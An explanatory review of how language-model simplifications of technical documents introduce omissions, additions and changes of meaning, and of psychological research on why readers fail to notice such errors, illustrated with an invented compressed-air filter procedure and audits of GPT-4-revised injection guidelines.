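# AI Simplifications of Technical Documentation: Their Errors and Whether Readers Detect Them

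## What AI simplification does to a technical text and how it can go wrong

Simplification means rewriting a text, called the source text, to make it easier to read while keeping its meaning. People now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to simplify technical documentation, which includes manuals, procedures, professional guidelines and other text that explains how a system works or how to carry out a task. A rewrite that goes wrong leaves the reader with misinformation, which is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

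The aviation industry developed a restricted form of English for maintenance manuals in the late 1970s, after airlines, most of them from countries where English is not the main language, asked for plainer manuals. Its descendant, Simplified Technical English, belongs to ASD, the European aerospace, security and defence industries association. The current issue, from January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary of about 900 approved words. ASD's reason for the standard is that people can misunderstand complex instructions, and misunderstandings can lead to accidents. A group called STEMG maintains the standard. STEMG's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a white paper from June 2026, accepts that language models can speed up drafting but warns that they can "introduce undetected inaccuracies".

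### What the model has to do

Simplifying a text combines several kinds of edit. *Med-EASi* (2023), a dataset of medical texts with simpler versions, lists four: deleting words or whole sentences, replacing hard words with easier ones, adding definitions or other information to explain a term, and inserting words only to fix the style. Long sentences also usually become short ones.

Researchers paid little attention to adding explanations until *Elaborative Simplification* (2020) named the practice and cited older evidence that it helps language learners. *Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (Wu, Sheffield and colleagues, 2023) argues that treating simplification as translation from hard to easy English overlooks these additions. Models seem better at cutting than adding. On the English and Asian-language sentences in *OasisSimp* (2026), they scored highest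 for deletion and lowest for addition.

Simplification should preserve a text's meaning, even though it involves removing and adding things. *Making complex text understandable* (Ardila and Kakarmath, 2025) discusses Simplify, a feature of Google's phone app, and distinguishes simplifying from summarising, which may drop information, and from explaining, which often adds it. Simplify should do neither, and Google notes that its output can therefore be longer than the original passage. But Ardila and Kakarmath say one medical passage became easier to follow partly because the new version added definitions of "emphysema" and "fibrosis". Any workable rule has to permit additions that help a reader understand what is already there.

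Summarising has a looser standard than simplifying, because readers don't expect a summary to include every detail. A plain language summary, for instance, is a short account of a research study for people without training in the field. A maintenance procedure, however, is defective if simplifying it removes its details.

Answering a question without a source also differs from simplifying a text. A user who asks a chatbot how to change a filter gets steps that the model composes from its training, with no document to check them against. A simplification can be compared with its source, though perhaps not by the reader, who wanted a simpler text because the source was hard to follow. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice, but this figure does not separate questions asked without a source from requests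 to simplify.

### Omission, addition and change of meaning

Each of these edits can go wrong. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, compared original and simplified sentences from Wikipedia and news articles and sorted the errors into deletions, insertions and substitutions. In their toy examples, "Yesterday I bought a bagel" becomes "I bought it" (deletion), a trip becomes a trip to Alaska (insertion), and a shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs becomes one with 200 of each (substitution). They graded severity as 0 for a trivial change or none, 1 for a real change that preserves the main idea, and 2 for a change that destroys the main idea, with a separate label for gibberish. The models they tested are obsolete, but similar categories are still used. In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, by Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar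 Madabushi (2026), pharmacists checked hospital medicine guidelines rewritten by GPT-4 for omissions, additions and changes of meaning, and found omissions most often.

An omission is the loss of information that the reader needs. Simplifying a text requires cutting, so the difficulty is deciding which information the reader needs. *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) treats a text as a set of facts and defines an omission as an important fact in the source that is missing from the simplified version. Which facts are important depends on the audience.

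Omitting even a few words can change a text's meaning. Devaraj and colleagues quote a licence that lets people add short cover texts to a list "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omitted those four words, so it appeared to allow the same additions in the unmodified version, which the original licence implicitly forbids. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on simplified legal text, gives the example of a clause that loses its maximum coverage amount.

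A text can still read well after an omission. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives an example using a planted error, which is an error researchers put into a text on purpose to see whether people notice it. The edit deleted the "sick day rules" from advice about a diabetes drug, so a patient might keep taking the drug through a vomiting illness and be seriously harmed. A quality check rejected the edit because the closing line still mentioned the rules, which made the gap visible. If that line had also been deleted, the advice would have looked shorter but complete.

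An addition is content in the simplified text that is not in the source. It can pass for a paraphrase. In an example from Devaraj and colleagues, a medical review noted "methodological limitations" in its studies, and a model's simplification described the studies as "of poor quality". The 2026 SimpleText competition for simplification software included a task of finding unfaithful content. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) lists the task's five labels: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. A fluent claim with no basis in the source is much harder for readers to notice than a repeated sentence.

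A simplification changes the meaning of a text when it keeps a statement but alters what it says. The pharmacists in Jones and colleagues found "hypotension" (low blood pressure) changed to "hypertension" (high blood pressure), "mg/mL" changed to "mg", a possible side effect changed to a probable one, and a safety warning weakened. Replacing a word with a more common one can also change the meaning. In *Towards Trustworthy Lexical Simplification* (2025), a model replaced the Spanish "desequilibrado" (unbalanced) with "equilibrado" (balanced). The model had given the wrong word a high probability, so a filter for unlikely suggestions was of little use against it.

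The categories overlap. Vendeville and colleagues use the same example under two headings. In it, the source text reports a study in which aspirin made heart attacks less likely among the over-50s but did not help younger patients, and the simplified version is "It reduces the risk of heart attack." This version omits the age condition and also makes a false general claim. Anyone who counts errors by kind has to choose which category to put it in, and the totals depend partly on that choice.

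Software detects some of these errors better than others. Programs can compute a similarity score, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning. Devaraj and colleagues compared several such scores with human ratings of error severity. For BERTScore, a common one, the rank correlation was −0.75 for deletions, −0.40 for insertions and −0.13 for substitutions, where −1 would mean that the score always falls as errors get worse. Substitutions may be harder to detect because a change such as one wrong unit leaves almost every other word in place.

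### Faithfulness and factuality

A comparison with the source text measures faithfulness: whether everything in the simplified text has support in the source. Factuality is whether a statement is true of the world. Vendeville and colleagues illustrate both with a sentence about autonomous vehicles as a focus of current research. A version in which researchers are "not at all interested" in them is unfaithful. A version with the added explanation that autonomous vehicles "can fly" contradicts nothing in the source sentence, but it fails on factuality. (It is unfaithful as well on the definition above; Vendeville and colleagues reserve that label for contradictions.)

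A statement can be true but unfaithful to its source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the document places the Games and answers "Paris", its answer is true but unfaithful to the document. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria for answers that have a reference text. An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness if the reference contradicts a claim, or if a specific claim such as a date or a number is untrue. A true detail that is absent from the reference therefore fails on faithfulness but passes on factual correctness.

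Someone using a machine needs a simplified manual that is both faithful to the original and factually correct. A faithful simplification of an out-of-date manual repeats its mistakes, and a tip the AI adds may be true in general but wrong for that machine.

The word "hallucination" usually means fluent model output that is either false or unsupported by its source, which blurs the distinction between the two. Bang and colleagues criticize the lack of an agreed definition. Their own covers inconsistency with the training data or the input, but not factuality. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

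### An invented procedure

The procedure below and its simplifications are invented. The procedure is for changing a compressed-air line's filter, which sits inside a screw-on bowl.

| Step | Source text | Sound simplification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close the inlet valve. | Close the valve that lets air in (the inlet valve). |
| 2 | Prior to removal of the bowl, open the drain valve and wait until the gauge indicates 0 bar. | Open the drain valve. Wait until the gauge shows 0 bar. Only then go to step 3. |
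| 3 | WARNING: Residual pressure can eject the bowl and cause serious injury. Unscrew the bowl and replace the filter element. | WARNING: Air left inside can shoot the bowl off and seriously injure you. Unscrew the bowl. Put in a new filter. |
| 4 | Refit the bowl and tighten to 12 N·m. | Screw the bowl back on. Tighten it to 12 N·m with a torque wrench, a tool that measures how hard you turn. |
| 5 | Close the drain valve, then reopen the inlet valve gradually. | Close the drain valve. Then open the inlet valve slowly. |

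The torque wrench is an addition, strictly speaking, but it helps the reader do what step 4 requires. These are not so helpful:

| Faulty wording | Error | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: "Open the drain valve." | Omission: lost precondition (0 bar) | The reader unscrews the bowl while it is still under pressure. |
| Steps 2 and 3: "Unscrew the bowl. Then open the drain valve and wait until the gauge shows 0 bar." | Change of meaning: wrong order of steps | The same injury, although no instruction is missing. |
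| Step 3: "Be careful, the bowl may come off suddenly." | Change of meaning: weakened warning | The reader expects a nuisance and may not bother to wait. |
| Step 4: "Tighten the bowl as hard as you can." | Change of meaning: vague wording in place of a quantity | The bowl cracks. |
| Step 5: "Open the inlet valve slowly, so that the new filter can soak up water." | Addition: false explanation | Nothing today. On a dry day the reader may open the valve fast. |

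The steps are easy to put in the wrong order. The source sentence mentions removing the bowl first, although that step happens second, and a model that splits the sentence into a list can lose the "prior to". Models are generally weak at ordering steps. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the steps of wikiHow procedures, and the best of 12 models restored the original order for 63.0% of them, and for 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Simplifying is easier because the source already has the right order.

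Human writers have long had rules against such faults. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Writer's Guide for Technical Procedures* (1992) has a separate section for *Prerequisite Actions*. Under *Action Steps With Warnings Cautions And Notes*, it requires each warning to appear immediately before the step it applies to. It also cites an industry study that traced a quarter of human performance events to a failure to provide proper warnings and cautions.

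Vague wording does more harm in a procedure than in an essay. In an essay, the surrounding sentences usually make up for the loss, but each step of a procedure depends on the state left by the one before, and some steps cannot be undone. People also follow procedures to avoid improvising. In *Technical Procedures Writer's Guide*, Greenwald-Yarnell, Gilmore and Schutte give consistency and fewer human errors as reasons for having procedures. Chang and colleagues therefore judge a procedure as a whole and look for a "critical failure", a fault severe enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. In one of their examples, the seller of a share in a jointly owned apartment must notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days before the transfer. A model's version included the notary and the registered letter but omitted the wait.

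Many deviations are harmless. Rahmani and colleagues accept instructions for checking how long a Linux computer has been running that leave out the "-p" after the command, because it only affects how the answer looks. But they count it as a critical failure when a recipe for turning ordinary flour into cake flour leaves out the cornstarch, because sifting cannot replace it. A reader who knows neither baking nor Linux could not tell which omission matters.

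Longer procedures are more likely to contain an error after simplification. If each step independently had a 98% chance of being simplified without error, a ten-step procedure would have about an 82% chance of containing no errors.

### From an error to a mistake

For a bad simplification to do damage, an error must be present, the reader must fail to notice it, and the reader must act on it. The probability of all three is

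e × (1 − d) × u

The probability that a reader acts on an error in a simplification is e × (1 − d) × u. Here e is the probability that the simplification contains an error that matters, d is the detection rate, or the share of those errors that the reader notices, and u is the share of unnoticed errors that the reader acts on. As an example with invented values, suppose e = 0.20, d = 0.40 and u = 0.50. Out of 1,000 simplified procedures with at most one such error each, 200 contain an error. Readers miss 120 of these errors and act on 60, so the probability is 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%.

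Each factor depends on the one before it. Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are obvious and readers catch 80 of them, while the other 100 are subtle and readers catch none. The detection rate is still 0.40. If a better model then removes every obvious error, e is halved, and with d and u unchanged the formula predicts 30 harmful outcomes per 1,000 procedures. The real number is 50, because readers catch none of the remaining errors and d has fallen to zero. For the same reason, it is not safe to combine in the formula an e from a study of medical guidelines, a d from an experiment with programmers and a u from a survey.

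A detection rate also means little without the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct statements that a reader marks as wrong. Someone who marks every statement detects 100% of the errors without telling them apart from the correct statements. If a page has 20 statements and two are wrong, a suspicious reader who marks ten, including both errors, has a detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 44% (8 of the 18 correct statements). A trusting reader who marks only one of the errors and nothing else has a detection rate of 50% and no false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues report the two separately for software that labels hallucinations, because a single agreement figure may not show whether a labeller flags too much or too little. False alarms by human readers can also cause problems, since someone who wrongly doubts the instruction to wait for 0 bar may skip the wait.

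## Why models make these errors and why readers may miss them

Additions, omissions and changes of meaning probably have different causes. To explain a term, a model has to supply facts that the source text lacks, and it may get them wrong. To reach a lower reading level, it has to cut words, and qualifiers such as "in adults" or "may" are easy to cut. The resulting text is easy to follow, and several lines of psychological research suggest that people are less inclined to doubt what they read when it is easy to follow. Most of this research did not involve AI simplification, so it offers more predictions than measurements of whether readers detect these errors.

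### Why a model guesses

When a model adds a torque wrench to the filter procedure and defines it, it draws on its training. This is fairly safe for a common tool, which training text describes often. Explaining the purpose of a particular washer in a particular pump model is riskier, because that information may appear in the training text only once or not at all.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of what happens then. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

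Their account starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns the statistical patterns of a very large body of text. Imagine sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Spelling follows patterns, so a good learner can sort spellings well. Birthdays follow none, so a learner that never saw a date can only guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which generates text inherits this difficulty:

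g ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here g is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and m is the share of statements that the model's own probabilities would misclassify in an equal mix of valid statements and errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid statements and possible errors. δ measures the model's miscalibration, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. So if m is 0.10 and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of the output is wrong. A related result is that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

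A model could still avoid the error by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues think that later training discourages this, because most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.8 points. For this reason, they want the main tests to be scored differently.

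If the account applies to simplification, false explanations should cluster around rare, product-specific details, and models should explain common terms correctly. This seems plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not test simplifications. The account is less obviously relevant to a changed dose or unit, since the model only has to copy the right value from the source. However, models do make mistakes about text in the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK".

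*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents both this account and a more pessimistic one, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs. The proof does not show how often errors occur on ordinary manuals. A more hopeful finding is that larger models are reasonably good at estimating whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. So a model may hold some information about which of its explanations are guesses, even when its wording doesn't indicate that they are.

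### Why a guess reads like knowledge

The wording of a wrong answer usually gives little sign of the error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models answering questions hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge is a reason to check an answer. But 40.2% of the unhedged answers were also wrong, and a reader who checked only the hedged ones would have missed 75.3% of the errors.

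Some of the questions left out what they referred to. Of the 471 answers that models attempted to these questions, 52.0% were wrong, and only 27 stated an assumption or noted the missing context. A user can create the same gap by pasting one paragraph of a manual into a chatbot, because the previous page may be needed to tell whether "the valve" means the inlet valve or the drain valve. A model that names one of them for clarity adds information, but the change looks like a helpful edit.

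Model-written text does not always sound more certain than human writing. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) reports that the models' explanations expressed slightly less certainty and were harder to read. How certain a model sounds probably depends on the task, and a request for plain words may change it.

Training on human ratings could make matters worse. Developers commonly have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. According to *The System Hallucination Scale*, raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers with scientific and technical backgrounds also favoured the model's simplified version over the original for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments and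 for simplicity in 70. Yet replacing terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard" with generic phrases could reduce technical precision. If raters reward the version that reads best and nobody checks it against the source, training on their ratings does little to make a model keep precise terms.

Preferences alone cannot establish that such training makes wrong answers more convincing. That would require comparing the same model's errors before and after the training. There is also evidence on the other side, as Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human ratings reduced hallucinations, including the repetition of common misconceptions.

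### Lost qualifiers

Qualifiers make sentences longer, so a model may drop them when it shortens a text. For example, "In dry air, the filter typically lasts a year" becomes "The filter lasts a year", which is easier to read but wrong for a damp workshop.

Simplifying a text without losing any detail makes it longer. *Know Your Audience* (August, Lo and colleagues, 2024) used extracts from ten research papers, with an average length of 483 words per extract. When the researchers let GPT-3, a model from 2020, remove details, its simplest versions averaged 259 words. GPT-3 also put incorrect information into 14 of 120 titles and sections, which one of the researchers replaced before anyone read them. When the researchers had a later model explain details instead of removing them, the simplest versions averaged 1,005 words. A user who asks for a simpler, shorter text is therefore asking for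 omissions, perhaps without realising it. A length limit might also make the remaining statements less accurate, but only a test that varies the requested length can show that.

Dropping qualifiers often produces what linguists call a generic, a statement about a whole category with no "some", "most" or "in this trial", such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models read such statements. They wrote generic, past-tense and hedged ("might" or "the study suggests") versions of 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals. They recruited 192 lay people, with at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each person saw one version of every conclusion and rated how widely it applied and how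 credible it was on five-point scales. Peters and colleagues also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

Scientists read the generics more narrowly than lay people did, and both models rated them as broader and more credible than lay people did:

| Group | How widely the generic applies, compared with lay people's rating | Credibility, compared with lay people's rating |
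|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Even a perfectly faithful simplification can therefore mislead, because a researcher may write a generic with the study's limits in mind and a lay reader will take the same words to cover more people. Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52% of the time, and one of its answers gave the reason that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. Not all models share this preference, since DeepSeek usually chose the "suggests" version, as people did. Rating sentences is also a different task from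 rewriting them, and Peters and colleagues stress that the ratings show patterns in a model's output, not what it believes. But earlier work they cite found that models replaced qualified claims with generics when summarising scientific texts.

Removing a hedge such as "might" broadens a claim, which makes it less accurate but can also make it more credible to readers. Across all groups, readers rated hedged statements 0.14 points less credible than generics. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* similarly found that the better lay readers recognised that findings were tentative, the less they trusted the text. But readers found past-tense statements very slightly more credible than generics, even though they thought these statements applied less widely. A writer can therefore use the past tense to limit a claim without losing readers' trust.

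### The easiness effect

Experiments on popular science suggest that readers trust the same claim more when it is worded simply. In *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), lay people read arguments for medical claims, some full of technical terms and others with those terms translated into everyday words. After reading the easy versions, they agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own judgment of it, and were less inclined to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect.

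*Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a later experiment in which Scharrer and another team gave 73 German adults four published articles on medical findings, two written for experts and two from the mainstream press. Readers agreed more with claims backed by the press articles and felt less need of an expert afterwards. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes the researchers' suggestion that simplified accounts may give readers the impression of "a fairly complete picture". This experiment is closer to ordinary reading than the 2012 one, but it is a weaker test of wording because real articles differ in more than their vocabulary.

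What the reader already believes also matters. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, tested 43 students who firmly believed that people cause climate change. Each read four short texts, two blaming human activity and two blaming natural causes, with one easy and one difficult text of each kind. When the claim fitted their beliefs, they rated their agreement at 5.63 out of 7 after an easy text and 4.79 after a difficult one. Their confidence in judging the claim from what they already knew was 4.56 against 3.51, and their wish to rely on an expert was 3.88 against 4.86. When the claim contradicted their beliefs, easy wording made no significant difference to any of these. (For agreement, the statistical test of whether belief changed the effect fell just short of significance, at p = 0.066.)

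The effect should apply to people reading a manual for an unfamiliar machine, because they rarely have beliefs that the text could contradict. It should be weaker when an error conflicts with something the reader knows.

The easiness effect is hard to remove. In *Watch Out* (Scharrer, Paper and Stadtler), 41 lay people read fictitious health claims, some with a label warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The label made people more sceptical, but easy texts seemed to keep their advantage over difficult ones. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025), 179 students watched animated summaries of psychology studies in either plain or scientific language. Plain summaries scored higher for credibility (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7) and for viewers' confidence that they could evaluate the study (3.52 against 3.11). Some students had first watched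 a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the effect and how to counter it, but it made no significant difference.

Some findings do not fit this pattern. In the same experiment, plain language did not significantly change how ready people felt to decide without further information. Salzmann and colleagues also describe studies in which references and details of method made texts more credible to lay readers. In one study that directly compared the effects of these scientific features and plain language, only the scientific features had a significant effect. A simplified manual that leaves out details such as part numbers might therefore seem somewhat less credible.

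A more important limit is that these experiments measured readers' agreement and confidence, not how many errors they noticed. Extra trust in a simplified text does no harm if the text is accurate. The prediction that readers who feel competent will check AI simplifications less, and so detect fewer errors, needs separate evidence. People may also skip checking for reasons unrelated to wording, such as lack of time.

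### Ease as a sign of truth

One explanation for the easiness effect is that readers mistake a simple text for a simple topic. Another relies on processing fluency, the feeling of how easy a mental task is. Schwarz (2018) notes that familiar material is easier to process than new material, so ease is a useful clue to whether one has met something before. But ease also has other sources. In *Metacognitive experiences as information*, Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues (2021) list print fonts, handwriting, sound quality and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among them.

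In a 1999 experiment, Reber and Schwarz varied the colour contrast between written statements and their background. People were more likely to judge a statement true when it was easier to read. If simpler vocabulary has the same effect, readers are slightly more likely to believe a false explanation in plain words than the same explanation in jargon. That is an assumption, though, because contrast and vocabulary make text easier to read in different ways.

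Ease of reading can also affect how well people think they have understood a text. Psychologists call it an illusion of knowing when someone wrongly believes they have understood. August and colleagues had 199 people read summaries that a professional science writer had prepared at three levels of complexity. On a five-point scale, readers' confidence in their understanding was 0.59 points higher for the simplest version than for the researchers' own wording, and 1.16 points higher among people who had never heard of the topic. August and colleagues did not test comprehension, so the results don't show whether this was an illusion of knowing, and the readers' confidence may well have been justified.

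People who knew the topic well behaved differently. Each summary had five sections that readers had to click open, and the most knowledgeable group skipped 0.68 more of them in the simplest version than in the most technical one. This is worrying if it holds, because these readers are the best placed to catch an error. But the finding rests on very few people, since only 26 of the 597 familiarity ratings in that study were at this level. Across all three of August and colleagues' studies, people skipped the section on the research's limitations most.

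### The Moses illusion

Readers can miss an error even when they know the correct fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Bible story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews the research on this illusion, which began with experiments by Erickson and Mattson. Their participants knew that some questions might be unanswerable and had the knowledge to spot the wrong names, but still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time. The rate fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements that began with the wrong name and asked whether they were true. Replacing Moses with Nixon made the illusion disappear.

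Speckmann and Unkelbach ran four new experiments with 914 people. In the first, 98 students answered 40 multiple-choice questions, each with a "can't say" option. Half the questions contained a wrong name or term. On these 20, students gave the expected but wrong answer 9.74 times on average and chose "can't say" 7.88 times. They also chose "can't say" on 2.12 of the 20 sound questions. In the terms used for simplified texts, that is a detection rate of roughly 39% and a false alarm rate of roughly 11%. A separate group from the same university could supply only 69.7% of the right terms, so some students will not have known the facts, and those who did probably detected more than 39% of the errors. In later experiments, the prospect of winning or losing money weakened the illusion only a little, which suggests that laziness is not the main cause.

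The usual explanation is partial matching, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and stop once enough of it fits. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* calls this settling for a "good enough" representation. The closer the wrong word is to the right one in meaning and sound, the more often people miss it. Readers may therefore miss some of the errors that pharmacists found in simplified hospital guidelines. "Hypertension" in place of "hypotension" is a Moses error, with the right topic, nearly the right sound and the opposite meaning. Swapping the drain valve and the inlet valve would be another.

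Expertise reduces the illusion, according to research that Speckmann and Unkelbach cite. But many people who ask for a simplification are worse off than the students because they never knew the right answer. Someone who has never changed a filter can miss a wrong valve simply because they don't know which one is right. The illusion helps explain why more knowledgeable readers might also miss such errors.

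Making text harder to read can help readers notice errors slightly more often. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) found that people were more likely to notice the wrong name in the Moses question when it was printed in a difficult font rather than an easy one. But the difficult font also led to fewer correct answers to a question without an error. Part of the gain may therefore have come from people distrusting obvious answers in general, which raises both detection and false alarms.

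### Brain responses to missed errors

In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied what happens at the moment a reader misses an AI error. They recorded the brain's electrical activity in 27 people, mostly students. In each trial, participants saw a photograph for six seconds, then read a sentence about it, shown one word every 750 milliseconds, and judged whether the two matched. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, wrote the sentences. Each person read 120 of them, half of which contained a hallucination, meaning here a detail that the photograph contradicted.

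People judged 84.29% of the sentences correctly. They caught 90.88% of errors about relations between things, 89.30% of errors about which things were present, and 86.18% of errors about attributes such as number or state. These differences were not statistically significant. Based on these figures, each person missed about seven errors and wrongly rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences.

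Errors that people recognised produced a larger response than correct words did, starting within about a tenth of a second and recurring at later stages that researchers associate with processing meaning and rechecking. The response to missed errors did not differ significantly from the response to correct words at any stage. Software trained on the recordings to tell recognised errors from correct words achieved a best score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For missed errors, it scored about 0.5.

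Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent, coherent text fails to trigger the brain's usual checking. Their data are consistent with that, but the experiment did not vary fluency, so it cannot show that fluency was the cause. Looking away from the relevant part of the photograph would produce the same result. With about seven missed errors per person, the study could reliably detect only medium or large differences, so it may not have detected a weak response to those errors. Around 400 milliseconds, responses to missed and recognised errors did not differ significantly from each other either, and Zhu and colleagues raise the possibility that people register some conflict without becoming aware of it. The task was also easier than checking a manual, because everyone had just seen the photograph they needed to identify the errors.

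### How simpler wording could help

There is a good case for the opposite prediction, that simpler wording helps readers notice errors. A reader who is struggling with the vocabulary has little attention left for asking whether the content makes sense. A beginner who does not understand the words "residual pressure can eject the bowl" cannot object to them, but might well object to "unscrew the bowl, then let the air out", because that resembles opening a shaken bottle.

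Some of the evidence above supports this. Moving the wrong name to the front of a short statement roughly halved the Moses illusion, and the shorter sentences of a simplified text could likewise make a wrong word easier to notice. In Song and Schwarz's study, a difficult font made people worse at answering questions that contained no error. In an earlier study that Scharrer and colleagues discuss, people read political proposals in simple or complex language. Simple language strengthened both their support for proposals they agreed with and their opposition to those they disagreed with. Their opposition may have grown because they could more easily see what they disagreed with. Scharrer and colleagues did not find that simple language strengthened disagreement with scientific claims, but the claim itself was easy to understand in every version of their texts, so plain wording could make less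 of a difference.

Both predictions can be right, but for different errors. Plain wording should help most when an error conflicts with something the reader knows or can see, such as a step that refers to a part the machine lacks. It should help least when the error is a plausible but false explanation of something unfamiliar. When a condition has been omitted, there is no wrong word for the reader to notice. Researchers would need to plant the same error in an original text and its simplified version to find out which effect is stronger, and count false alarms as well as detections.

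## Experts comparing simplified texts with their sources

An expert who compares a simplified text with its source can find errors that are not visible in the simplified text alone, such as a missing warning. Researchers use these comparisons to estimate how often simplifications contain errors that matter. The comparisons are less useful for estimating how often ordinary readers notice these errors, but when several experts check the same text, their disagreements give a rough idea of how many errors even a specialist misses.

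### Guidelines for giving injections

Of these audits, the one by Jones and colleagues used the texts closest to real technical procedures. They took 20 guidelines from the Injectable Medicines Guide, an online resource from the UK's National Health Service that explains how to prepare and give medicines by injection or infusion. The guide is mainly for nurses and, like a maintenance manual, consists largely of steps, quantities and warnings. GPT-4 revised the guidelines, with instructions to make them clearer without changing their content. Three intensive care pharmacists then independently compared 153 subsections with the originals, looking for clinically important differences.

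| Type of error | Found by one pharmacist only | Found by two | Found by all three | Subsections affected, out of 153 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 14 | 8 | 8 | 30 (20%) |
| Addition | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 (5%) |
| Change of meaning | 16 | 2 | 0 | 18 (12%) |

Most subsections were intact, but a nurse needs the whole guideline to be right, and the pharmacists found errors in 18 of the 20 guidelines. GPT-4 sometimes omitted the entire content of a subsection, such as the advice on compatibility, and sometimes a single detail, such as information about one of several doses. It also changed meanings, for example by writing "hypertension" for "hypotension" and "mg" for "mg/mL". The errors clustered in certain drugs and subsections, but Jones and colleagues found no pattern that would have let them predict where errors would occur.

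The researchers caused some of the omissions themselves. They had misread advice from earlier research, so they instructed GPT-4 to remove information about the size of infusion bags. Six of the pharmacists' 12 comments about omissions from the dilution subsections concerned bag volume. Even if those six comments were about six different subsections with no other omissions, 24 of the 153 subsections still lost relevant information for some other reason. An ordinary user could make a similar mistake by asking a chatbot to leave out "unnecessary technical details".

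The similarity scores were high even for guidelines with errors. BERTScore ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 for the 20 guidelines, whereas Jones and colleagues cite an average of 0.815 for pairs of professional translations of the same sentence. The guideline for amiodarone, a heart drug, scored 0.95, although it was among the four with the most errors. The one for levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, scored lower, at 0.92, and no pharmacist found anything wrong with it. The researchers had told GPT-4 to keep the similarity above 0.9. They hoped this would make it stay close to the original, even though it cannot calculate such a score, but three guidelines scored 0.88.

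GPT-4's versions of the guidelines, which contained these errors, were slightly easier to read than the originals. The SMOG grade, which estimates the years of education a reader needs, fell from 12.3 to 12.0, while the Flesch-Kincaid grade, another readability measure, did not change significantly. The pharmacists found GPT-4's version easier to understand in 26 of 60 comparisons and the original easier in 11. They praised GPT-4's concise wording and bullet points but noted that some of the brevity came from leaving information out.

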